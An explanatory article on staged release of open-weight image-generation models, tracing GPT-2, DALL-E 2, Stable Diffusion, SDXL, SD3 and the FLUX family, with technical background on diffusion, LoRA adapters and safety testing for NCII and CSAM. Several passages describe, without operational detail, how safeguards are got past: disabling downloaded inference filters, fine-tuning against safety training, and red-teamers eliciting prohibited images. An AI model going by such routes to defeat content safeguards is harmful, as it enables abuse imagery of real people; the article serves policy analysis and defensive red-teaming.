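# Staged Release of Open-Weight Image-Generation Models

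## What is an open-weight image model, and why does the order of release matter?

An open-weight image model is an AI model that generates images and whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and change it without telling the developer. With many well-known image generators, however, the company keeps the weights on its servers, and users send requests and get images back.

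Some developers that publish weights use staged release, which means widening access to a model in steps, with a chance to test, fix or stop before each one. They let a few selected users try the model, ask outsiders to attack it, fix what they can, and perhaps sell access from their own servers before putting the weights online.

The term "open-weight" implies less disclosure than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any model whose parameters, or weights, the public can download, and notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. FLUX.2 [dev], which the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, is an example. According to the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of what developers disclose, the company put the weights behind a sign-in page and did not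 release the training code or a list of data sources. Outsiders can run and modify the model, but they cannot rebuild it or look up which images it was trained on.

### From noise to a picture

Many current image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models, such as the FLUX models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces both types to the idea of gradually destroying images with noise and training a neural network to reverse the process.

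*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes how one member of the family is trained. For each training picture $x$, the training program draws random noise $\varepsilon$ and mixes it with the picture to get $z_t = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a text, and predicts $\varepsilon - x$, the direction from the picture to the noise. The program measures the squared error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this over millions of pictures.

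To make a new picture, the software travels the same road in the opposite direction:

1. It converts the prompt into numbers, $c$, that the network can use.
2. It draws an image of pure random noise.
3. The network takes in the noisy image and the prompt and predicts the direction, $v$.
4. The software moves the image a short way along that direction, towards less noise: $x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\,v(x_i; t_i, c)$.
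5. It repeats the last two steps until $t$ reaches 0.

The model generates an image in short steps rather than one jump because, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains, the network's prediction at each moment points towards the mean of all the clean images that fit the noisy one. At the start, nearly every image that matches the prompt still fits, so their mean is a blur. After a short step, fewer images fit, and the next prediction is sharper.

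Batifol and colleagues put the usual number of network evaluations at 50 to 250, which is slow, so developers often "distil" a finished model by training it further to need fewer evaluations. The newest open-weight FLUX image model comes in base and distilled versions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports timings using 50 steps for the base version and 16 for the distilled version, which makes a one-megapixel image in about four seconds on a high-end gaming card.

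Modern systems rarely work on pixels. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the field's move to "latent" space, a compressed code for the picture that a separate decoder turns back into pixels at the end. The network can also take pictures as input. FLUX.1 Kontext encodes an uploaded picture, which can be a photograph of a real person, and appends it to the sequence that the network processes. One model can therefore handle both text-to-image (a picture from words alone) and image-to-image (a picture from words and an upload).

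### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRAs

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. The image generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion of them, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A more compact build runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. The weights together determine what the model will and won't draw, and the file contains no list of rules that someone could read or delete line by line.

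Fine-tuning is further training that changes what a finished model does. A furniture shop might train a model on photographs of its own sofas until the model draws them faithfully. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and produces a second full-sized file. Training a LoRA, or low-rank adapter, takes less memory and produces a smaller file because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models. If $W$ is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. On the language model GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed by a factor of three.

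The result is a small add-on file, or adapter, that people can share separately from the model. Developers encourage this kind of training. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B* model card (the information page that accompanies the download) recommends the model for fine-tuning and LoRA training, and FLUX 3 Image Klein supported LoRA training from its first day. But the technique works for any subject, so an adapter can teach a model to depict a sofa or a particular woman's face.

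### The harms that release tests look for

Published safety tests of image models deal mainly with two kinds of picture: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII here means synthetic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. CSAM also includes synthetic images. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the working criteria that human labellers used in the FLUX.2 tests. They judged possible NCII by factors that included whether the person in the output was undressed and could still be identified from the prompt, the uploaded pictures or general knowledge. They judged possible CSAM by age, nudity anywhere in the frame and other sexual or abusive features.

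Both harms already occur. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, downloaded just under 15 million times in total. Of the more than 2,000 models it analysed in detail, 96% targeted women. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose tip line received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those totals include reports of other offences, such as grooming guides, so they overstate the number of cases involving images.

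People also worry about faked pictures that pass for news, imitation of artists' work, and biased portrayals of groups, but published tests cover these much less. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* model card describes several rounds of outside testing, all concerning CSAM and NCII. The last used about 2,800 prompts on the version proposed for release. The company supplies a filter for intellectual property but reports no test results in that area. It relies on usage terms, a sample watermark and links to a standard for labelling AI images to guard against deception. The card for the smaller 4B model lists bias as a limitation in one sentence. The company says it evaluated "a number of risks", so it may have run tests that it did not publish.

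The explanation may be partly practical. A labeller can usually tell from the prompt and the output whether an identifiable person appears undressed, but a picture of a flooded street becomes deceptive only when someone posts it with a false caption. These cards are also detailed by the standards of the field. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the published documentation of ten popular open-weight video generators and found that only one described testing for sexual content and none mentioned staged deployment.

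### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can filter the training data. Black Forest Labs removes known CSAM with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and also removes several categories of lawful nudity and pornography. It filters out the lawful material because a model can combine features from different images, so training on lawful pornography and innocent pictures of children may be enough for it to produce an unlawful composite.

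A developer can also adjust the model's weights to suppress certain concepts. After the main training, Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its models over several rounds so that a request for forbidden content produces a harmless image.

It can also add an inference filter, which is software around the model that checks prompts, uploads or finished pictures while the model runs and blocks any it recognises as disallowed. The filter does not change the weights.

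As long as the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer controls all three. If a new trick gets past the safeguards, the company can tighten the filter the next day, close the accounts involved, and later swap in a retrained model without users having to do anything. But a developer may not use these controls well. Kamachee and colleagues point to Grok, a closed system, whose image-editing feature produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of a wave of misuse that began in late December 2025.

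Downloading a model affects the three safeguards differently. The effects of data filtering and safety training remain in the downloaded weights, but the developer can no longer adjust them in copies that others hold, and the new holder can train against them. The filter is separate code that may not come with the download and that the user may choose not to run. Kamachee and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs reserves the right to check known deployers at random. For the 4B model, the company only encourages filters or review. Such licence terms have some force against an identifiable business but very little against an anonymous person running the model on their own computer.

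Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is a fair description of filters, but it is too strong for filtering of training data and safety training, which take at least some data, computing time and skill to undo. However, Black Forest Labs concedes that its FLUX.2 evaluation could not directly measure how well these two safeguards withstand fine-tuning.

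### From internal use to free download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open with training data included. Whether to vet users is a separate decision in this scheme, since a developer can vet people before they use a server or before they download a file. The range for the FLUX models has only five steps.

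| Access | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and hired testers | Early saved versions of FLUX.2 | Anything, including never releasing it |
| Private beta | Selected companies or researchers | FLUX 3 in July 2026 | End the trial, retrain, replace the model |
| Hosted API | Customers with an account | FLUX 3.1 Image | Filter, log, limit, ban, replace the model |
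| Gated download | Anyone who signs in and accepts a licence | FLUX.2 [dev] | Stop new downloads, pursue known violators |
| Free download | Anyone | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Publish a better version and hope people switch |

Real releases do not always fit these categories. When Black Forest Labs (2026) announced FLUX 3, the design platform Canva, the picture-editing service Picsart and three other companies were already testing it. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the company offers hosted access and invites businesses to license FLUX weights and run customised models on their own infrastructure. A licensed copy leaves the developer's servers, but it goes to a named customer under contract, and the public cannot download it.

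A developer loses the most control in moving from a hosted API to a gated download. Solaiman observes that a host can track use and revoke access, while gating a download is unreliable because someone who has the file can pass it on. Solaiman still considers the gate a useful barrier. It identifies some of the users and slows casual misuse.

A release's reach also depends on what people can do with it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which is what the developer makes available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. In 2023 Solaiman described hardware as an obstacle because home computers were unlikely to run large, powerful models. Hardware is now much less of an obstacle for image models. FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, needs compression to fit on a top gaming card, but FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on modest ones. In Black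 Forest Labs' own comparisons, Klein rates above the older hosted model FLUX.2 [pro].

### Why the order matters

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards because it doesn't know where the copies are and cannot delete them. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that if someone finds a weakness in one of its models after release, the company cannot fully withdraw the affected version.

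The argument for putting the reversible steps first is that the same repair prevents less harm at each later stage of release. For example, a certain kind of request might reliably defeat a model's safety training. If testers find this weakness during internal testing, the developer retrains the model and nobody outside is affected. If someone finds it while the model is available only through an API, some harm may already have happened, but the developer can block the request and replace the model for everyone at once. If someone finds it after the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the weakness will keep the old one.

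Waiting has drawbacks too. Solaiman warns that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies and shut out researchers who might find faults the developer missed. Outsiders may be able to find some faults only once they have the weights. A developer can learn from a hosted trial how people misuse prompts and uploads, but little about what they would do with fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues mention a partial remedy, a hosted service that lets users fine-tune the model while the developer watches and patches.

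All of this also assumes that the developer controls when the weights are released. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, and according to Solaiman, the weights leaked twelve days later.

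## How did the first open image models reach the public?

OpenAI staged the release of a language model three years before anyone did the same with an open image generator. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains the company's reasoning. The larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI worried more about people using them for fake news or automated abuse. Releasing a small version first let the company see what people did with it before deciding whether to release the next.

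Between releases, OpenAI's staff monitored forums known for disinformation and organised hate. In May it published sample texts from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could train detectors on them. It also signed agreements with four outside institutions, including Cornell University, which studied whether readers believed the model's disinformation, and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied whether text from the model remained detectable after fine-tuning.

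The monitoring found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and skilled criminal groups would be much harder to detect. They also reported that GPT-2 still needed close human supervision to produce consistently convincing text, so its weakness may have done as much as the release plan to limit misuse. Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the copy, and a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. The nine months gave people time to prepare, but OpenAI could not have kept the capability to itself for much longer.

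OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 to a gradually widening audience, rather than releasing the model itself in stages. People had to join a waiting list, as Rodrigues (2022) noted in *'Stable Diffusion' Tool Debuts To Bring Open-Source AI Art Creation To Everyone*. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI commissioned independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model produce what it should not), required users to state their intentions, blocked prompts for explicit content or celebrities, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system as problems came up. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Solaiman records that OpenAI began offering the model through an API seven months after launch.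 Because OpenAI never published the weights, it could still use what it learned from early users to change the service for everyone.

### The Stable Diffusion beta

Robin Rombach and colleagues at CompVis, a research group that had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich, developed Stable Diffusion with Patrick Esser of the company Runway, using computing power supplied by the London start-up Stability AI. The first outside users reached it through the chat platform Discord, where they typed a prompt into a channel and a bot replied with pictures. The organisers let new testers in in waves, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. Stability AI reported in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August 2022 that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, or up to 170 each on average.

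Stability AI wrote that this output had given it "numerous insights" but did not list them. The announcement does document that image ratings from an earlier group, the alpha testers, helped build the filter that picked "beautiful" pictures for the training set. There is no record of early testing having a comparable effect on the model's safety.

The Discord channels did contain evidence about safety, though. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022), in *DiffusionDB*, downloaded 14 million images from the server, about eight days of output at the rate Stability AI reported, along with 1.8 million distinct prompts. The server's rules banned sexual, violent and hateful images, moderators removed offending posts, and a filter blurred pictures it classed as explicit, but some explicit images still got through. Nobody can tell from this dataset how many, because the detector that Wang and colleagues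 used was inaccurate. When they checked a sample by hand, fewer than a third of the images it had flagged were explicit, and they estimated that it caught only about 30% of explicit images.

Testers made over 65,000 images from prompts that named Donald Trump and over 48,000 from prompts that named Joe Biden. Some testers asked for politicians in humiliating situations, such as under arrest. Others asked for pictures that would support a conspiracy theory about vaccines, or for an invented scene from the war in Ukraine. Female celebrities also appeared often in the prompts, sometimes in a sexual context that Wang and colleagues thought could count as non-consensual pornography.

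NCII, one of the two harms that release tests now concentrate on, was visible in the beta before the public had the weights. The beta probably understated the problem, because its users were mostly enthusiasts, by Wang and colleagues' guess, and were working on a server where moderators could see what they made. It is unclear whether anyone at Stability AI or CompVis checked the prompts for NCII before the end of August. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the beta is not reported to have included red-teaming for intimate imagery, and that Stability AI published no account of such tests. Someone may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no measured failure rate from 2022 to compare with later models.

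The people involved foresaw a problem. On 8 August Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, the site that was to host the weights, warned in a group chat that someone could take the open model without its safeguards, generate "horrible things" that a hosted service would have filtered, and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. The message later became evidence in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a British copyright and trade mark case in the High Court of Justice. The message mentions discussions on a "Safety Squad" server, so people were also considering safety. But Passos was writing explicitly about branding, and suggested giving the open model a different name from the filtered service.

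### Twelve days of research access

The second stage began on 10 August, when researchers could apply for the weights. ActuIA, a French AI news site, put the number of researchers at about 1,000. In CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*, the page that accompanied the code, the developers wrote that they were limiting access to academic research "to prevent misuse and harm". They called this an experiment in safe publication and said they were already working on a public release under a more permissive licence. The research licence barred recipients from passing the weights on without consent.

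Unlike the Discord testers, this group could run the model without the server's filter and fine-tune it, so their stage could in principle have revealed more, but it lasted twelve days. The shortest interval in the GPT-2 release was about three months, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. To fix a fault before the stage ended, a researcher would have had to obtain the files, find the fault and report it, and the developers would then have had to retrain the model and check the result.

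The records do not show that the developers retrained Stable Diffusion between its research and public releases. Researchers had received three checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), numbered 1.1 to 1.3. On 22 August the public received those three and a new one, 1.4, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended and described as only "a few extra training steps" on from 1.3. According to Esser (2022), *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, the code update that made the release public, versions 1.3 and 1.4 both continued from version 1.2, on the same selection of images and with the same settings. Version 1.3 had 195,000 further steps and version 1.4 had 225,000.

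Version 1.4 was trained for 30,000 more steps than version 1.3, less than 3% of the total of about 1.17 million. Neither Esser nor Stability AI mentioned any training against forbidden content. Even if the extra steps had fixed some fault, people could still download version 1.3 from the same page.

The two stages differed mostly in how the model was packaged. The new licence, dated 22 August, allowed commercial use but prohibited certain uses, including exploiting minors and harassing people. It also reserved the licensors' right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The licensors had no technical means of enforcing either provision on a downloaded copy.

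The code that came with the weights checked each finished picture with a safety classifier and swapped in a stock image if it detected explicit content. The August update also added an invisible watermark, to help viewers identify the pictures as machine-made. Stability AI told users that they could readily adjust the classifier. CompVis, for its part, advised against building products on the weights without further safety mechanisms, noting that the training data included adult material. (Researchers later found child abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which that data came.)

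The filter, rules and plain warning had some value for companies that wanted to use Stable Diffusion responsibly. But the licence, classifier and watermark are separate from the weights, and the developers could have prepared them without giving anyone early access. There is no sign that the developers used the research stage to find and fix faults in the model before its public release, if that was the stage's purpose.

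### Did the weights leak?

The model probably leaked before its public release, although the date is uncertain. In its report on the release, ActuIA wrote that the model had already leaked and that users of the anonymous message board 4chan had made nude images of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* repeats this account with the word "reportedly" and dates it 17 August 2022. That entry relies on a single news article, and the date is for the incident as a whole, so the leak may have happened earlier.

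Solaiman dates the leak to twelve days after the first hosted release but doesn't say when that release was. Twelve days after 10 August is 22 August, when the weights became public anyway. If Solaiman was counting from the start of the Discord beta, which was already running by 10 August, the leak came earlier. A beta that opened on 5 August would put the leak on 17 August and make the two accounts agree, but that opening date is a guess. The safest reading is that the weights leaked some days before the public release, most likely while researchers had them.

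These accounts also do not identify who was responsible. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, had been worried about a leak. In a July chat quoted by the High Court of Justice, he told colleagues not to trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch". A simple calculation supports his concern. If each of 1,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for illustration, but for any small probability, the risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients.

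A leak makes an early release stage as irreversible as a public release. People willing to use a leaked file get the model before those who wait for permission, and may never see the licence or the warnings. Further delay then mainly holds up the people who follow the rules, which puts pressure on the developer to publish the model.

The leak made little difference because it gave the public unrestricted access only days before the developers were going to publish nearly identical weights. It would have mattered far more if they had been using the time to retrain the model or had not yet decided whether to release it.

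In the High Court of Justice, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that CompVis had published the version 1 weights of Stable Diffusion on its own pages, although Kamachee and colleagues, like most people, write that Stability AI released the model. The court had to settle the point because Getty Images wanted to hold Stability AI liable for the downloads. The judge found that Stability AI had funded the work, helped with it, publicised it and run a hosted version. No single organisation was therefore plainly in charge of the last step of the staged release. If Stability AI had seen something alarming in the beta, it would have needed CompVis to agree to wait.

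By mid-October, people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times, according to a company press release cited in the judgment. Kamachee and colleagues describe early misuse as largely confined to celebrities, whose appearance the model had already learned from its training data. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique that was not available during the beta, appeared in September. It let users train the model to reproduce a private person's appearance from three to five photographs.

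### From Stable Diffusion 2 to Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI changed the order with version 2.0, the first version whose weights it published itself. It released the weights first, although that step could not be reversed. According to the High Court of Justice, it put them online on 24 November 2022, opened API access a day later, and added the model to DreamStudio, its own web service, in about a week.

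With its next major model, SDXL, it went back to testing first, and took longer over it.

| Model | Hosted access | Weights for researchers | Weights for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Discord beta, under way by 10 August 2022 | 10 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 25 November 2022 | No separate stage | 24 November 2022 |
| SDXL | 13 April 2023 | June 2023 (version 0.9) | July 2023 (version 1.0) |
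| Stable Diffusion 3 | Preview 22 February 2024, API 17 April | No general research release | 12 June 2024 (Medium version) |

The SDXL beta was available through the API, DreamStudio and Discord. The Decoder reported that nearly 7,000 people had made more than 700,000 images on Discord by June. Testers there also submitted 54,000 images to contests called "Showdowns", which produced 3,521 winners. Developers can learn from such contests which images people like, which is useful but has little to do with what the model should refuse to draw.

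Version 0.9 was the research stage. Stability AI offered the weights for a limited period before the open release "to collect feedback and fully refine the model", whereas CompVis's stated aim in restricting access in 2022 had been to prevent harm. Stability AI asked researchers to apply through Hugging Face with an academic email address and required them to accept its *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*. It allowed about a month for this stage, compared with twelve days in 2022. The general public could use 0.9 through ClipDrop, another of the company's web services, without getting the weights.

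The stages were longer and better organised than in 2022, but it is hard to establish whether the feedback improved the model's safety, because the company had become less open about how it built its models. For version 1, anyone could count the training steps between the researchers' copy and the public one. The High Court of Justice observed that the SDXL model cards no longer recorded how the company had trained the models and did not mention adult or violent images in the training data, which the version 2 cards had disclosed.

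Stability AI opened a preview of Stable Diffusion 3 with a waiting list on 22 February 2024, saying that it wanted to improve the model's performance and safety before an open release. It sold access through its API from 17 April and published weights on 12 June. The time from first outside use to free download was almost sixteen weeks, slightly longer than for SDXL.

However, Stability AI had announced models of between 800 million and 8 billion parameters, and in June it released only one for download, the 2-billion-parameter Medium. It kept a larger version on its own servers. Hosted use of a larger model is a weak guide to how a smaller one, with different weights, will behave on someone's own computer. GPT-2's staged release had the same limitation in reverse, since OpenAI learned from small models and then released larger ones.

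A developer can also stop at the hosted stage without releasing the weights. Stability AI put Stable Diffusion 1.6 on its developer platform in November 2023, and the company had still not published the weights when the High Court gave judgment two years later.

Several of the original researchers had left by the summer of 2024, and that August Rombach, Esser and others launched Black Forest Labs and the first FLUX models.

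## What happens during a private beta?

Black Forest Labs (2024) released its first models on 1 August 2024, the day it announced its own launch, apparently without a private beta. It sold the strongest version, FLUX.1 [pro], through an API and put the weights of two others, [dev] and [schnell], on Hugging Face. The announcement mentions neither a beta nor a safety test. It compares the models with their rivals on visual quality, prompt following, lettering and variety. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, an article on the launch, the company's evaluation consisted of roughly 800 people comparing FLUX.1 images with competitors' images.

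Replicate and fal, two hosting companies, were already running [dev] on launch day, so a few outsiders must have had the model earlier, but that kind of access is for getting software to work. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1-dev*, the chip maker's information page for the model, covers architecture, inputs and hardware but has no section on safety measures. NVIDIA's page for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], released less than a year later, has a long safety section written by Black Forest Labs. The two pages show that disclosure changed between the releases. They also suggest that safety practice changed, although Black Forest Labs may have tested FLUX.1 without publishing anything.

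### Four weeks from beta to download

FLUX.1 Kontext edits an uploaded photograph according to a typed instruction, such as moving the person in it to a snowy street, while keeping the face recognisable. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Kontext and the BFL Playground* (2025) advertised this as editing with "no need for finetuning". Someone who wants pictures of a private person generally has to train an adapter first if the model takes only text, but Kontext needs just one photograph. This also makes NCII easier to produce if the safeguards fail, which may be why the company released Kontext more cautiously than FLUX.1, though the announcement doesn't give that reason.

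On 29 May 2025 the company made [pro] and an experimental version called [max] available to customers through its API and its partners' services. It put the 12-billion-parameter [dev] version into a private beta "for research usage and safety testing", and anyone interested had to send an email. The company also announced that hosting partners and Hugging Face would later distribute [dev] to the public.

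The company released the weights publicly on 26 June 2025, 28 days after the beta opened. ComfyUI Wiki's *Flux.1 Kontext Dev Open Source Version Released with Native ComfyUI Support* (2025) is dated the same day. In those 28 days, the company had to read applications, set up testers, let them test, and make and check any fixes. By Solaiman's estimate, substantial research alone could have taken the whole period.

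Black Forest Labs had also publicly committed to releasing the weights before any beta user could report a problem. In its press release of 29 May, the company promised an open-weight version "over the coming weeks" and did not mention the beta. It could have broken that promise, but a tester who found a serious problem in mid-June would have been asking it to change a schedule it had already published.

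### From training data to approval

The model card has the fullest account of what the company did before release. Unsloth's *FLUX.1 Kontext dev* reproduces it alongside an unmodified copy of the weights. (Unsloth republished the files so that people could skip the sign-in on the official page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*, where users must share contact details and accept the licence.) The card describes this sequence:

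1. The company filtered several categories of "not safe for work" content out of the pre-training data, the large collection used for the main training.
2. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM from the post-training data, which it used for the later rounds. "Known" material is material that someone has already identified, so this step cannot catch everything.
3. It fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress particular behaviours and concepts. The aim was to stop people from producing CSAM or NCII either from a text prompt or by transforming an uploaded picture.
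4. Throughout this work, its own staff and outside testers evaluated checkpoints to find what still needed fixing. The outside tests covered 21 checkpoints of [pro] and [dev].
5. Outside testers then ran a last evaluation on the release candidates, again with and without uploaded pictures.
6. On the strength of those results, the company approved [pro] for release through its API and [dev] for release as weights under a non-commercial licence.

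Testers found requests that got through, the developers trained the model against them, and a later checkpoint went back for testing. This loop is the part of the sequence most likely to have improved the weights themselves, and Stable Diffusion's release in 2022 has no documented equivalent. The figure of 21 measures how often outsiders tested the models, but not what they found. The card does not break it down between [pro] and [dev], so the downloadable model may have received most of the testing or very little.

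Batifol and colleagues say the safety training used "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training". A classifier is a model that sorts material into categories, here presumably acceptable and forbidden. Adversarial training usually means collecting inputs that make a model fail and training it to handle them correctly. The technical report covers this in one sentence, so outsiders cannot tell how much training this involved or which examples it used.

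Black Forest Labs also published few details of the result. It wrote that both candidates showed "very high resilience" and that [dev] did better than similar open-weight models, but it didn't give a violative rate (the share of test prompts that yield a prohibited image), the number of prompts or the names of the comparison models. It didn't publish a pass mark either, so outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have stopped the release. The company disclosed more about testing for FLUX.2 later that year.

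Inference filters were another layer, and they differed between the two versions. On the company's API, filters from Hive, an outside supplier, checked prompts, uploads and finished pictures for CSAM and NCII. Customers could not switch these filters off, but they could adjust others, such as the one for gore. The [dev] repository also included filters, but whoever downloaded it had to run them themselves.

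### Beta users and contracted testers

The beta does not appear in that sequence. The card attributes the 21-checkpoint tests and the last evaluation to third parties trying to elicit CSAM and NCII. The beta users, by contrast, had answered an open invitation and could be doing any kind of research. Some may have run their own safety tests. Black Forest Labs has not published how many people it admitted, what it asked them to do, what they reported, or whether it changed anything as a result. Its announcement of the public weights, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, covers performance, hosting, compressed versions and licence terms, but not the beta.

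The dates also cast doubt on whether the beta changed [dev]. The card describes a single final evaluation covering the candidates for both [pro] and [dev], and [pro] went on sale on 29 May. If the testers examined both together before that date, [dev] had already passed its last test when the beta opened. Any repair prompted by a beta user would then have produced a new checkpoint that needed testing again, and the card mentions no such test. If the testers instead examined [dev] separately in June, reports from the beta could have influenced the final version. The company has not published the test dates. The beta may have improved the model's safety, but there is no public evidence that it did.

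ActiveFence, an AI testing company that now trades as Alice, has published a case study of its contracted work on FLUX. Its specialists wrote hundreds of prompts by hand to test the limits of the safeguards, particularly on NCII and child safety. They agreed risk thresholds with Black Forest Labs and stored every output to compare successive rounds. The weaknesses they found informed retraining. According to Alice, Black Forest Labs had run its own safety evaluations but wanted outsiders to look for hidden weaknesses and keep up with abuse methods being shared online.

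*ActiveFence Partners with Black Forest Labs to Strengthen Safety for FLUX* (2025), published by Grove Ventures, an investor in ActiveFence, is a supplier's account of its own success and does not establish who tested Kontext. The page dates from late October 2025 and refers to "multiple model releases" without listing them. Kontext was Black Forest Labs' main release that year up to then, so it is a plausible candidate. For the next family, FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs (2026) named Cinder as its outside tester and said the red-teaming took place before each of five open-weight releases.

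Customers using [pro] formed another group, probably much larger than the beta group. The company could learn from their requests what people wanted to do with an image editor, including what they tried and failed to do. But the requests were a poor guide to what [dev] would produce, partly because those customers used the model through the filters. The two versions also differed in their final training. Batifol and colleagues report that the company distilled them by different methods and trained [dev] only on editing, while it also trained [pro] to make pictures from text.

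### What a few weeks of use can reveal

Ordinary users are good at finding uses that the developer did not think of. Batifol and colleagues criticize earlier tests of image editors for relying on artificial examples, so they built KontextBench from real uses collected from the public. It has 1,026 image-instruction pairs based on 108 pictures, including personal photos. In 193 of the pairs, nearly a fifth, the task is to show a given character somewhere new. So one of the things honest users most want, the same person in a different scene, is also what someone making NCII needs. A developer that learns this from real requests knows that it cannot simply remove the capability and has to train the model to tell the uses apart.

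Testers doing real work also find faults in quality. When the beta opened, Black Forest Labs already knew that the model sometimes ignored instructions and that repeated editing degraded a picture. One example was visibly damaged after six edits. People who edit pictures all day can report how often these faults occur and whether they matter to them. They can also find faults in the software around the model. From its first day, Kontext [dev] had to work in several programs and on graphics cards with different amounts of memory.

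Such faults can go unnoticed in compressed builds. Fukuyama reports in *NVIDIA RTX AI Accelerates FLUX.1 Kontext* that NVIDIA and Black Forest Labs shrank the model from 24 gigabytes to 12 for one generation of gaming cards and to 7 for the next. Each compressed build stores the weights less precisely and can behave slightly differently from the original. A beta user would quickly notice ruined faces, but a small weakening of the safety training would be much harder to spot. The model card does not mention separate safety tests of the compressed builds.

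The size of a beta limits which faults testers can find. Suppose 50 testers each make 20 edits a day for 28 days, or 28,000 edits in total (these figures are invented, since the real ones are not public). The chance that a fault with probability $p$ per edit appears at least once is $1-(1-p)^{28{,}000}$. That is about 94% for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 edits, but about 3% for one that occurs once in a million. By May 2025, customers had generated 700 million images through APIs with the FLUX.1 family, according to the company's press release. A one-in-a-million fault would appear about 700 times in that many images.

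This calculation applonly to faults that people find by accident, not to deliberate misuse. A request that reliably defeats the safeguards may never come up in the beta, however many pictures people make, because nobody there is looking for it. Someone who plans to abuse the model has little reason to ask to join, and if they do get in, they can behave well until the weights are public. Contracted testers fill part of this gap because the developer pays them to act like attackers, but they have a limited budget and a deadline, while attackers after release have as long as they like and can learn from each other. Volunteers are also poorly placed to test for CSAM, since producing it is a crime in many countries.

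Later fine-tuning is harder still to anticipate. fal's *Announcing FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] Inference & Training*, a post about the release of the weights, offered customers LoRA training as well as image editing. Black Forest Labs had tested the original model, but not the variants people could now train from it. Beta users who had the weights could have tried some fine-tuning, but not with techniques that did not exist yet. A longer beta in 2022 might have included testing with DreamBooth, but no beta can last long enough to cover every later tool.

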